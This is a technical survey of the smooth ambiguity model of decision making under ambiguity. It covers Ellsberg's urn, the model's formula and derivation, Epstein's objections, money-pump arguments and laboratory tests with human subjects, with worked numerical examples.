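# The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji

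## How the model works

The smooth ambiguity model is a rule for choosing between options when it is unclear which probabilities apply. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed it in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005) and derived it from assumptions about preferences. Like other models of ambiguity, it separates risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities (as with a fair coin), from ambiguity, where several assignments of probability look possible and the chooser does not know which is right. In the standard theory, subjective expected utility, this difference does not affect choice. The chooser settles on one set of probabilities, uses it to average the utility of each option's outcomes, and takes the option with the highest average. The smooth model keeps most of this procedure and adds one function, whose curvature measures how much the chooser dislikes not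 knowing which probabilities are right.

### Ellsberg's urn

Most work on ambiguity goes back to an example in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or green in a proportion the chooser doesn't know. Someone draws one ball at random, and the chooser may bet on its colour. Each bet is an act, which in decision theory means an option described by the outcome it gives in each possible state of the world.

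| Act | Red ball | Blue ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on blue | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or green | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on blue or green | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and they also prefer blue-or-green to red-or-green. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), reports that experiments have confirmed this pattern. The usual explanation is that people prefer bets with a known probability of winning. Red wins with probability one third, while blue wins with a probability somewhere between zero and two thirds. The middle of that range is also one third, and nothing suggests that blue is rarer than green, yet people choose red. Blue-or-green likewise wins with a known probability of two thirds, while the probability for red-or-green could be anywhere from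 one third to one.

No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers the bet on red to the bet on blue must think red more likely than blue, but preferring blue-or-green to red-or-green requires the opposite belief, since both of those bets include green. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived subjective expected utility. It says that if two acts pay the same amount on some event, the size of that payment should not affect their ranking. The bets on red and on blue both pay nothing on green. Raising that payment to $100 turns them into red-or-green and blue-or-green, and most people then reverse their preference.

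In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, the 2002 working paper that became their 2005 article, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji grant that it is debatable whether switching is rational. But they think it is beyond debate that many people would, on deliberation, find the violation justified.

### The formula

Suppose the chooser thinks three urns possible: one with no blue balls, one with 30 and one with 60. Each gives a probability model, a candidate assignment of probabilities to the states of the world, written π. The chooser also has a view about which model is right. This is the second-order prior, written μ, and here it puts one third on each urn. For an act f, the value is

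V(f) = E_μ φ(E_π u(f)),

where E stands for an average, u is an ordinary utility function over outcomes, and φ is an increasing function which this report calls the ambiguity function.

The first step in computing V(f), the value of an act f, is to calculate the act's expected utility under each probability model. Applying φ to each expected utility and averaging the results with the weights in μ gives V(f). This value is on φ's scale, so applying φ⁻¹ converts it back to utility. The result, φ⁻¹(V(f)), is the act's certainty equivalent, the sure level of utility that the chooser ranks equal to the act.

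In this example, winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, so expected utility equals the chance of winning. The function φ is the square root.

| Bet | No blue | One third blue | Two thirds blue | Average of square roots | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.333 |
| Blue | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.465 | 0.216 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 | 0.667 |
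| Red or green | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.798 | 0.637 |

The decision maker prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefers a bet on blue or green to a bet on red or green, which is Ellsberg's pattern. The prior μ is symmetric between blue and green, so the preference for red comes entirely from φ and not from a suspicion that blue is scarce.

### Where the ambiguity function comes from

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji derive φ from three assumptions about preferences, which give it a meaning. Without that derivation, the square root in the expected-utility formula could look like a trick to get the right answer.

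Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji begin with lotteries, which are acts whose outcomes depend only on a device with agreed probabilities, such as a roulette wheel. They assume the chooser ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utility function u. The curvature of u then represents the chooser's attitude to risk, as in standard expected utility theory.

The next assumption concerns second-order acts, which are bets whose payoff depends on which probability model is right, such as a bet that the urn holds no blue balls. The chooser is assumed to rank these by expected utility too, using the subjective probabilities μ, but with a utility function v that may differ from u. In the working paper's example, a manager has heard different forecasts from several experts, and a second-order act is a bet on which expert is the best informed. The manager may give one expert a 20% chance of being the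 best informed, yet feel much less sure of that figure than of the 20% printed on a lottery ticket. The model can represent that feeling because v may differ from u.

The consistency assumption links the chooser's ranking of acts to their ranking of second-order acts. Under a given model π, an act f amounts to a lottery. Let c(π) be the sure sum of money that the chooser finds just as good as that lottery. By the consistency assumption, the chooser ranks f exactly as they would rank the second-order act that, for each model π, pays c(π) if π is the right model.

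The sure sum c(π) satisfies u(c(π)) = E_π u(f), so c(π) = u⁻¹(E_π u(f)). The chooser values the matching second-order act at E_μ v(c(π)), which equals E_μ v(u⁻¹(E_π u(f))). If φ = v∘u⁻¹, the function that first applies u⁻¹ and then v, this value is E_μ φ(E_π u(f)).

In a numerical example, u is the square root of the prize as a share of $100 and v is the fourth root of the same share, so φ is also a square root. A bet on red pays $33.33 on average, but a risk-averse chooser with this u values it at only $11.11. A bet on blue is worth $0, $11.11 or $44.44 to the same chooser, depending on the urn. Averaging v over these three values and converting the result back to dollars gives the blue bet a value of $4.66. Risk aversion accounts for the fall from $33.33 to $11.11, and ambiguity aversion for the further fall to $4.66.

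### What the curvature means

The chooser is ambiguity averse if φ is concave, neutral if it is linear and ambiguity seeking if it is convex. These attitudes are defined by choices. An act has an expected utility under each model, and these can be averaged using the models' probabilities, given by μ. An ambiguity-averse chooser always likes getting that average for certain at least as much as the act itself. In other words, they dislike mean-preserving spreads in expected utility, which move the possible values further apart without changing their average.

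A concave φ produces this dislike by Jensen's inequality, because the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. The converse is harder to prove, because the available acts might not generate enough different spreads to reveal the whole shape of φ. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore consider a chooser who entertains just two models, each giving probability one to an event that the other gives probability zero. Suitable acts can then produce any pair of expected utilities, and a chooser who dislikes all those spreads must have a concave φ. The argument also assumes that u and v stay the same when the chooser's beliefs change. Since φ = v∘u⁻¹, a concave φ also means that v is more concave than u, so ambiguity aversion here is extra risk aversion about which model is right.

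When φ is linear, the outer and inner averages merge. The chooser behaves as if there were a single model, the μ-weighted average of all of them, and the result is ordinary subjective expected utility. In the urn, the average model gives each colour a probability of one third, so the chooser is indifferent between red and blue. Decision theorists use the term "reduction" for collapsing a lottery over lotteries into a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. A chooser with a curved φ generally does not reduce μ and the models in this way, and the formula can reproduce Ellsberg's pattern only because of this.

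### Constant ambiguity aversion

A side effect of using the square root is that the discount for ambiguity shrinks as expected utility rises. The discount is 0.117 for the blue bet (average 0.333) but only 0.030 for red-or-green (average 0.667), even though the two bets are equally ambiguous, with possible chances of winning that span two thirds in both cases. The discounts differ because the square root flattens out as utility rises. The standard measure of curvature is −φ″/φ′, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji call the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. For the square root it equals 1/(2x), so it falls as expected utility x grows.

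One can ask instead for a constant attitude: adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of two acts should never change their ranking. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only two kinds of ambiguity function satisfy this, up to rescaling. One is linear. The other is exponential,

φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α,

where α is the coefficient of ambiguity aversion, the same at every level of utility (a negative α describes an ambiguity seeker). The certainty equivalent becomes −(1/α) ln E_μ e^(−α·E_π u(f)). In the urn it gives these values:

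| α | Blue | Red or green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 0.179 | 0.513 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.355 |

In every row, the discount is now the same for the two bets, and the values of red (0.333) and blue-or-green (0.667) don't change. The size of α is meaningful only relative to the scale of utility. If winning were worth 100 instead of 1, an α of 0.05 would describe the same person as an α of 5 does here.

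As α grows, the value of the blue bet falls towards zero, its value in the worst urn. Maxmin expected utility, the rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), also values the bet at zero, because it judges an act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability models. The 2005 article describes maxmin as a limiting case of the smooth model with infinite ambiguity aversion. The proof in the working paper uses a sequence of power functions, but a short calculation is enough for the exponential family and a finite list of models. The certainty equivalent is at least the worst model's expected utility and exceeds it by at most ln(1/m)/α, where m is the weight that μ gives to the worst model. For the blue bet at α = 50, this upper bound is ln(3)/50, or 0.022, the same as the value in the table.

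A small weight m slows the approach but doesn't stop it. If the chooser put only one chance in a thousand on the urn with no blue balls, the blue bet at α = 50 would be worth about 0.138. When α is large enough, even that remote possibility determines almost all of the bet's value. In the limit, μ affects the value only through which models it gives positive probability.

### A prior tilted towards bad models

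There is another way to read the exponential case. Ask how much the certainty equivalent rises when an act does slightly better under one particular model. Differentiating the expression above gives the answer: each model counts in proportion to

μ(π) e^(−α·E_π u(f)),

that is, its prior weight multiplied by a factor that is larger the worse the act does under it. Scaled to add up to one, these weights form a new prior, tilted towards the models that are bad for the act. For the blue bet at α = 5, the urns with no blue, one third blue and two thirds blue started with equal weights and now have about 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03.

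The bet's expected utility under the tilted prior is 0.071, which understates its certainty equivalent of 0.179 because it omits a penalty of 0.108 for the tilting. The penalty is 1/α times the relative entropy between the tilted prior and μ (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another). The tilted prior minimizes the sum of expected utility and this penalty, as if a pessimist were choosing the prior to make the act look bad, and the certainty equivalent is that minimum. A large α makes the penalty small for any given departure from μ, so the tilted prior shifts towards the worst model. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, likewise note that aversion to uncertainty about the prior can sometimes motivate preferences of the smooth form.

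The tilt depends on the act, so the argument that no single prior fits does not apply to the chooser. When the bet is on blue, the chooser gives extra weight to the urn with no blue balls, and when it is on red-or-green, they give just as much extra weight to the urn with 60 blue balls. The tilted prior formalizes Ellsberg's description of people in ambiguous situations as acting "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than their best estimates implied.

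### Belief and attitude

What does this buy that maxmin does not already offer? The main claim in Klibanoff and colleagues is separation. Ambiguity belongs to the chooser's beliefs and sits in μ, while attitude to ambiguity is a matter of taste and sits in φ, so one can change either and leave the other alone. (The working paper had "information" where the published abstract has "beliefs", a small change that makes μ more plainly subjective.)

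The urn example can illustrate the effect of changing only the chooser's beliefs. Machina and Siniscalchi use the same square root, but their chooser considers only two urns, one in which all the non-red balls are blue and one in which they are all green, and thinks them equally likely. The certainty equivalent of the blue bet then drops from 0.216 to 0.167 because the bet is more ambiguous, while the chooser's attitude to ambiguity stays the same.

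An example in the working paper shows the effect of taste alone. An investor divides a dollar between a safe asset that returns 15% and an ambiguous one that either doubles the money or returns it unchanged. The investor thinks the chance of doubling is either one quarter or three quarters, and considers the two equally likely. With those beliefs and risk aversion held fixed, the share in the safe asset rises from 13% with no ambiguity aversion to 34% at α = 20 and 68% at α = 200. More risk aversion would also move money into the safe asset, so it is hard to tell the two tastes apart from the investor's choices here. They have opposite effects when the alternative to the ambiguous asset is a risky one with known odds, which pays three dollars or one with equal probability. Greater ambiguity aversion then moves money into the risky asset, while greater risk aversion moves money out of it.

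Such exercises are harder to interpret under maxmin. A chooser with a larger set of models might know less, or might be more averse to the same ignorance, and we can't tell which from the set alone. If the set is taken to contain only beliefs, then every chooser has the most extreme attitude possible. Maxmin also ignores everything between the extremes. Another example in the working paper has four equally likely models. One act has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 under them, and another has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. A maxmin chooser is indifferent because the two acts have the same worst case. Their best cases are also the same, so a chooser who uses a fixed weighted average of the worst and best cases is indifferent too. An ambiguity-averse chooser in the smooth model prefers the first act, whose expected utilities vary less. With a square-root φ, this chooser values the first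 act at 2.45 and the second at 2.42.

The word "smooth" refers to indifference curves, the lines joining acts that the chooser ranks equal. Under maxmin these can have kinks. Suppose a chooser holds the blue-or-green bet, with a utility of 1 on either colour, and is offered an extra 0.11 on blue in exchange for 0.10 on green. The trade is a small gain on average, but it makes the bet's value depend on the urn's composition, and the maxmin value falls from 0.667 to 0.600. A maxmin chooser who entertains these three urns refuses, and would refuse the same trade at a tenth or a hundredth of the size. With a square-root φ the value rises slightly, to 0.669, and the chooser accepts. At five times the stakes it falls to 0.651 and the chooser declines. For small trades around an unambiguous position, the average gain exceeds the penalty for ambiguity, and the penalty outweighs the gain only as the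 stakes grow. Smoothness also makes the model easier to use, since the ordinary calculus of optimisation applies. The assumptions allow φ itself to have a kink, though applied work rarely uses one that does.

The separation claim assumes that μ and φ can be identified, but choices among ordinary acts do not always identify them. If φ is linear, for instance, any two second-order priors with the same average model lead to the same choices. Second-order acts, which are bets on which model is right, reveal μ and v directly. With an urn, such a bet can be settled by opening the urn and counting. It is much less clear what would settle a bet about a stock market, and Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji concede in their 2005 article, in a passage that Machina and Siniscalchi quote, that one may then need "cognitive data or thought experiments".

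Later work reduces this dependence. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth formula from preferences over acts whose outcome in each state is a lottery, with no separate ranking of second-order acts. They recover its components uniquely when the chooser believes that data could in principle reveal the true probabilities. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, denies that the model separates belief from attitude in the sense that applications need. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reject this criticism in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*.

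## Objections from thought experiments and money pumps

Epstein's version of Ellsberg's urn, the colour urn, holds three balls whose colours depend on a draw from a second urn, which Klibanoff and colleagues call the construction urn. The construction urn also holds three balls. One is labelled r, and each of the other two is labelled b or g, in a mix the chooser doesn't know. Drawing r puts one red, one blue and one green ball in the colour urn. Drawing b puts in one red and two blue balls, and drawing g puts in one red and two green. Someone then draws a ball from the colour urn.

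The chooser can bet on the colour or on the label. Epstein expects people to show Ellsberg's pattern in both cases, preferring red to blue and label r to label b. He argues that the preference should, if anything, be stronger for labels, because the chooser has no information about how the other two labels divide between b and g, whereas the procedure guarantees blue a probability of at least one ninth.

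As Epstein applies it, the smooth model rules this out. A bet on the label is a bet on which probability model of the colour urn is right, so it is a second-order act, and the 2005 article assumes that people rank second-order acts by expected utility. A chooser who thinks the three labels equally likely must then be indifferent between r and b, and expected utility cannot produce Ellsberg's pair of choices under any other second-order prior either. Epstein argues that it matters whether people really rank such bets this way, because the smooth model explains Ellsberg's choices about colours by how people treat uncertainty about the right probability model.

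### Can φ move between settings?

A variation on the experiment raises a more practical objection. The construction urn now holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and the chooser then learns that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. The bet on blue has become less ambiguous and should be worth more. But b and g are as symmetric as before, so μ still puts one third on each label. With a square-root φ, the blue bet is worth 0.216 both before and after the news. Since μ stays fixed, the value can rise only if φ becomes less concave, even though nothing but the chooser's information has changed.

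This matters in finance, where economists have taken a φ with a single parameter, found values that give sensible answers to Ellsberg-style bets, and used them to explain asset prices. Epstein sees no justification for this, because if φ changes with the information, a φ measured with urns is a poor guide to the same person's behaviour in a stock market. He does accept a narrower separation, in which two people face the same situation with the same μ and differ only in φ.

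In their 2012 reply, Klibanoff and colleagues argue that Epstein's states of the world leave out the label drawn. His states record only the colour of the ball, so his three models do not represent the number of b labels, and news about that number cannot change anything in them. Klibanoff and colleagues describe each state by both draws, the label and the colour. Each probability model then corresponds to a possible composition of the construction urn. In their version, that urn has six balls, two of them labelled r, which leaves five possible compositions. The table gives the chances of winning, and the certainty equivalents if the chooser thinks the compositions are equally likely and φ is the square root.

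| Construction urn | Bet on red | Bet on blue | Bet on label b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 b, 0 g | 1/3 | 5/9 | 2/3 |
| 3 b, 1 g | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| 2 b, 2 g | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 b, 3 g | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 0 b, 4 g | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Value with all five possible | 0.333 | 0.312 | 0.252 |
| Value with the middle three possible | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.318 |

A bet on label r wins with probability one third in every row, just like a bet on red. So the chooser prefers red to blue and r to b, and the preference for r over b is stronger, as Epstein thought it should be. Learning that the urn holds at least one b and one g removes the top and bottom rows. The value of blue rises from 0.312 to 0.327 because μ has changed, while φ stays the same.

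The larger state space also answers an objection about reduction. Epstein imagines an announcement confirming that the labels have the proportions the chooser had guessed. On his reading, nothing in the formula changes, so the chooser still prefers red to blue even though every probability is now known, which looks like a mistake in handling known odds. In the larger space, the announcement leaves only one possible composition. If that composition has two of each label, blue is worth 0.333, the same as red.

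Bets on the composition itself obey expected utility, but the chooser is still not neutral about them. With five equally likely compositions, a bet that the construction urn holds four b's is worth 0.04, and a bet against it is worth 0.64. The two values would add up to 1 if the chooser treated the event as having a known probability.

Epstein had partly foreseen this defence. He objects that the assumption about second-order acts becomes unfalsifiable if a modeller may enlarge the state space whenever bets on composition violate expected utility, because those bets then become ordinary acts. The problem is clearest when there is no physical construction urn and the chooser imagines one. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that an experimenter can build both urns and test the assumption there. They add that if the urn is imaginary, Epstein's own premises about its contents are just as unobservable.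 The modeller also cannot choose the states after seeing the results, because the states must cover whatever information the chooser receives.

The reply works for urns, where the experimenter's description settles what the states are. Nobody supplies such a description for a stock market, so Epstein's doubt about calibration still applies there, because the φ one infers depends on the choice of states. If someone values the blue bet at 0.312, their φ is a square root when the states include the label, but it is nearly linear, with a power of about 0.87 instead of 0.5, under Epstein's three models with equal weights.

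### What choices reveal

Even when everyone agrees on the states, choices among ordinary acts may not determine μ and φ. This problem arises when φ is linear, and also when it is quadratic, because then only the averages, variances and covariances of the models' probabilities affect choice. For example, with a quadratic φ, someone who gives equal weight to a 13% and a 53% chance of blue bets on colours exactly like someone who puts half the weight on 33% and a quarter each on 5% and 62% (percentages are rounded).

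Denti and Pomatto solve this problem for cases in which some feature of the state reveals which model is right. Formally, there is a function k from states to models such that, under each model π, the set of states that k maps to π has probability one. In an urn experiment, the state can include the urn's composition, which someone checks afterwards. If the chooser expects an endless series of independent draws from the same urn, the long-run frequency of each colour also reveals the right model.

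Under this condition, an analyst can discover from choices which events generate the ambiguity. The chooser obeys the sure-thing principle for events about which model is right but, if φ is curved, violates it for other events. Once the analyst has found the events that satisfy the principle, she can recover μ, and φ up to rescaling. This method doesn't require a separate ranking of second-order acts, so it avoids the assumption that Epstein attacked.

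The condition is demanding. Colour alone cannot meet it, because a red ball could have come from any of the urns. The state space in the 2012 reply doesn't meet it either. Label r followed by a red ball has probability one ninth under all five compositions, so no pair of draws can reveal which is right. The state must also include the contents of the construction urn. That is easy to arrange with an urn, but for a one-off event it may be hard to say what observation would show which distribution is right, and the theorem then doesn't help.

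If people become less sensitive to ambiguity as they become better off, their attitude to ambiguity may have changed, or they may now find different models plausible. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, lets both depend on the level of the certainty equivalent and designs choices that tell them apart. Some of these choices shift utility between states in the same model. If a composition makes blue twice as likely as red, the chooser should be willing to give up one small unit of utility on blue for two on red, so the model's probabilities can be inferred from this rate of exchange. Trades between states in different models identify the weights in μ and the local curvature of φ. Repeating both kinds of trade at several levels of utility shows whether the chooser's attitude or the plausibility of the models has changed.

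The method builds on Denti and Pomatto's condition. It also requires finitely many states, at least three groups of states that each identify a model, the same grouping at every level, and a nonlinear φ. Ozbek warns that a φ fitted separately at each level may vary even when the attitude does not change, because the choices at one level determine only part of the function. The paper is theoretical, so it describes what an experimenter would measure but reports no measurements.

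### Bets on two independent urns

Epstein's other thought experiment does not require second-order acts. Two administrators who have no contact with each other each fill an urn with 50 balls that are red or blue. The chooser can bet on drawing red from the first urn, bet on drawing red from the second, or take a 50-50 mixture of the two bets. The mixture wins if both balls drawn are red, loses if both are blue, and pays out on a fair coin toss if they differ.

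Epstein thinks the mixture does not help the chooser. The urns are unrelated, so a bad composition in one does not come with a good composition in the other, and the chooser should be indifferent between the mixture and either bet. He also expects an ambiguity-averse person to prefer a plain coin toss to a half-half mixture of red from one urn and blue from the other. Maxmin expected utility allows both judgements, but the smooth model with a concave φ does not, because a chooser who is indifferent about the first mixture, whatever the prizes, must also be indifferent between the coin toss and the second mixture.

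Klibanoff and colleagues agree about the coin toss but reject the indifference. They see the mixture as ordinary diversification because it halves the chooser's exposure to each urn. Suppose each urn is all red or all blue with equal chance, independently of the other, and φ is the square root. A single bet has an expected utility of 1 or 0 and is worth 0.25. The mixture has an expected utility of 1, ½, ½ or 0 and is worth 0.364. A bet spread over ten such urns would be worth 0.486, close to the 0.5 of a fair coin. Under maxmin, all of these urn bets are worth zero because every urn might be all blue.

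The gain depends on the urns' independence. If the chooser knew that both had the same composition, the mixture would be worth 0.25, like the single bets, and would not help under either the smooth model or maxmin. Epstein objects that the argument for diversifying would apply just as well if the probabilities in μ were objective, so the preference for diversifying reflects a failure to reduce compound lotteries and not ambiguity aversion. The reply is again that when the odds are known at every stage, there is only one model, so there is no variation across models to dislike. As advice, diversification looks better, because it is hard to recommend a rule that treats ten independent urns as no improvement over one. How people actually choose is an empirical question, as Epstein says, and experimenters have since tested it.

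### Paying to avoid news

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, raise a more general objection. They argue that anyone who is sensitive to ambiguity will, in some situations, give up something they could have kept for free and get nothing in return. The argument applies to the smooth model, maxmin and most of the alternatives because it uses only preferences between bets and makes no assumption about how to represent beliefs.

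For example, a chooser can bet on a fair coin or on the color of a ball drawn from an urn in which either 90% or 10% of the balls are red and the rest are blue. The chooser thinks the two compositions equally likely, φ is the square root function, and utility is proportional to money, with $100 having a utility of 1. A $100 bet on heads is then worth 0.5, and a $100 bet on red is worth 0.4. A bet on tails is worth the same as one on heads, and a bet on blue the same as one on red, so the chooser prefers either coin bet to either urn bet.

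Suppose the chooser can learn whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches blue. Elga and Gustafsson assume that once people have learned something, they compare acts only by the outcomes that are still possible, a principle they call Learning Elimination. If a lottery official announces that the winning number is 5 or 18, what a ticket would have paid if 200 had won no longer matters. Learning Elimination is weaker than the sure-thing principle, which restricts preferences before any news arrives and which defenders of ambiguity aversion already reject.

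If the coin and ball match, heads and red win in the same cases, so the chooser must be indifferent between them. If they don't match, heads wins exactly when blue does, and red exactly when tails does, so still preferring heads to red would mean preferring blue to tails, the reverse of the chooser's original preference. At least one of the two original preferences, for heads over red or for tails over blue, is therefore lost whichever answer the chooser gets, and the chooser can foresee this. In the numerical case, both are lost if the chooser updates each model in the ordinary way. All four bets are then worth 0.4 after either answer, because knowing how the coin relates to the ball makes the coin as ambiguous as the urn.

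The payment exploits this foreseen reversal. The chooser holds a bet that pays $99 on heads and receives an offer. They may exchange it at once for one that pays $98 on heads, and hear nothing. Otherwise they will learn whether the coin and ball match, and may then keep the $99 bet or take a $100 bet on red. After either answer the $99 bet would be worth 0.396 and the bet on red 0.4, so they would take red. But now, before the news, red is worth only 0.4 and the $98 bet is worth 0.49. The chooser therefore takes the $98 bet, although they could have kept the $99 one by turning down every offer. They would accept any prize above $80 to avoid the news. (Trimming the prize keeps the arithmetic simple. In the general proof the chooser pays a small penalty however the bet turns out.)

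This chooser looks ahead, but people who ignore how their preferences will change don't escape either. A different series of offers leads them to trade a slightly improved bet on red for a bet on heads and then, after the news, to trade that for the plain bet on red. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a similar argument about such people in 2009, but they thought that foresight avoided the problem. Elga and Gustafsson's argument also requires less foresight than earlier proofs, because the chooser has to expect rational choices only at points they can reach without having chosen irrationally. It still assumes that the chooser can always compare two acts, and that their preferences are transitive before and after the news.

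Elga and Gustafsson grant in a note that inferring irrationality from the loss requires a proof that suitable preferences without ambiguity sensitivity escape such pumps, along with answers to many objections. A defender might say that the dollar buys the chooser real protection against a later choice that looks bad by their present preferences. That explains the payment, but the defender then concedes that the chooser's present and future preferences conflict.

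### Which premise to give up

Dynamic consistency and consequentialism would together prevent the conflict while respecting Learning Elimination. Dynamic consistency means that people carry out the plan they judged best at the start. Consequentialism, which is close to Learning Elimination, means that payoffs in states the news has ruled out do not affect later choices. In a comment on Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Marciano Siniscalchi described the difficulty as having to choose two of three things: dynamic consistency, consequentialism, and full generality in the attitudes to ambiguity that a model allows.

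Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, show that both properties can hold in only three cases when φ is smoothly curved and concave and the news reveals which of two events has happened, each containing at least two possible states. In the first case, each model gives probability one to one of the two events, so the news rules out some models and leaves the others unchanged. In the second, the models give the two events different probabilities but agree on the conditional probabilities within each event. The third requires the exponential φ and a special structure of beliefs. Outside these cases, reversals occur even in Ellsberg's urn. In their example, with φ(x) = ln(1 + x), a chooser prefers betting on blue or yellow to betting on red or yellow, switches on learning that the ball is not yellow, and would pay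 to stay uninformed.

One response is the recursive version of the model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji developed for decisions over time in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences* (2009). The chooser works backwards, valuing each bet as it will look after each piece of news, and then applies the smooth formula to those values. This satisfies both properties for a fixed schedule of news and lets economists use dynamic programming. However, the value of a bet now depends on what the chooser expects to learn. In the coin example, a bet on heads is worth 0.5 if no news is coming, but 0.4, the same as the bet on red, if the chooser is going to learn whether the coin and ball match. In the second case the chooser no longer prefers the coin, so the proof's starting assumption fails.

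The drawback is that a bet on a fair coin loses a fifth of its value because of news the chooser could ignore. Savochkin and colleagues show that the overall initial ranking of acts also loses the smooth form, except in their three cases. And the protection holds only if the news arrives whatever the chooser does. Elga and Gustafsson's offer lets the chooser refuse the news, and comparing 0.49 without it to about 0.4 with it would again favour paying.

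Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, give up Learning Elimination instead. Their rules let later preferences depend on the plan the chooser started with, and require only that the best plan remain best. For the smooth model, their preferred rule multiplies the usual Bayesian weight of each model by

φ′(E_π u(g)) / φ′(E_π[u(g) | news]),

where g is the planned act and φ′ is the slope of φ. In the coin example, the best plan is to take the bet on red if the coin and ball match and otherwise to keep the bet on heads. If they turn out not to match, the rule puts a weight of about three quarters on the urn with 10% red, under which heads is now likely. The $99 bet on heads is then worth about 0.62 and the bet on red about 0.23. The chooser keeps heads as planned, and has no reason to pay a dollar to avoid the news.

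This is the most direct answer to the money pump, since the chooser keeps both the smooth formula and the same φ. But it makes belief depend on the chooser's plans. Someone who had planned to hold the bet on red would, after the same news, still give the two urns equal weight. Two people with the same evidence and tastes would disagree about the urn because they had made different plans. Anyone who wants μ to represent only belief will find that hard to accept.

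A chooser can also stick to the plan without changing their preferences, keeping the $99 bet after the news even if they would then rather switch. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this approach has its own problems when spelled out in detail. In the coin example, it requires a person to turn down a bet on red that they prefer at that moment because of a ranking they no longer hold.

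## Laboratory tests with people and language models

Epstein suspected that the smooth model describes people who mishandle compound lotteries, not people who dislike ambiguity. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, ran an experiment relevant to this suspicion in which subjects chose a colour to bet on in each of four urns. Each urn held ten balls, which could be red or black.

| Urn | Contents | Value with a square-root φ |
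|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five red, five black | 0.500 |
| 2 | Unknown | Depends on μ |
| 3 | Any number of red balls from 0 to 10, all equally likely | 0.417 |
| 4 | All red or all black, equally likely | 0.250 |

The last column uses a utility of 1 for winning and the known odds over compositions for μ. Anyone who reduces compound lotteries sees the same 50% chance of winning in urns 1, 3 and 4.

A first group of 104 subjects could win 2 Canadian dollars on each urn, and a second group of 38 could win 20. Subjects in both groups stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer drew a random offer, and the subject sold the bet at that offer if it exceeded the stated price. This procedure gives people with expected-utility preferences a reason to answer honestly.

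Only 23 of the 142 subjects put the same price on urns 1, 3 and 4, and 22 of those 23 were also neutral to ambiguity, pricing urns 1 and 2 equally. Of the other 119, just six were neutral. If the two traits were unrelated, one would expect only four or five people to have both. Most of the remaining subjects followed one of two patterns, which were about equally common. In one, prices fell from urn 1 to urn 3 to urn 4, as in the table. The other fits a theory of Uzi Segal's in which people distort probabilities at each stage of a lottery, and so value urns 1 and 4 equally and urn 3 less.

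This is awkward for a model that separates μ from π because μ is subjective. Klibanoff and colleagues replied to Epstein that when the odds are known at every stage, there is only one probability model, so φ has no effect. Urns 1, 3 and 4 should then have equal prices, as maxmin in its usual form also predicts. The smooth formula can produce falling prices only if v differs from u even when the experimenter supplies the odds, and Halevy points out that this difference needs its own explanation. A φ estimated from Ellsberg bets might therefore combine a dislike of ambiguity with a dislike of two-stage lotteries.

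Later experiments found a looser connection than Halevy did between reducing compound risks and being neutral to ambiguity. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, report that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound risks. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found the association much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when it was objective. Most subjects reduced objective compound lotteries if the probabilities were simple enough. Both results fit the smooth model better than Halevy's do, because φ most plausibly measures an attitude to ambiguity in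 people who calculate compound odds correctly and still avoid the unknown urn.

### Mixing bets on separate urns

Klibanoff and colleagues disagreed with Epstein about whether an ambiguity-averse person gains by spreading a bet over two independent urns. In *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2019) based an experiment on this disagreement. Mukerji also co-developed the smooth model. The experiment compares that model with α-maxmin expected utility, which takes a weighted average of an act's worst and best expected utilities. Here α is the weight and is unrelated to the coefficient of ambiguity aversion.

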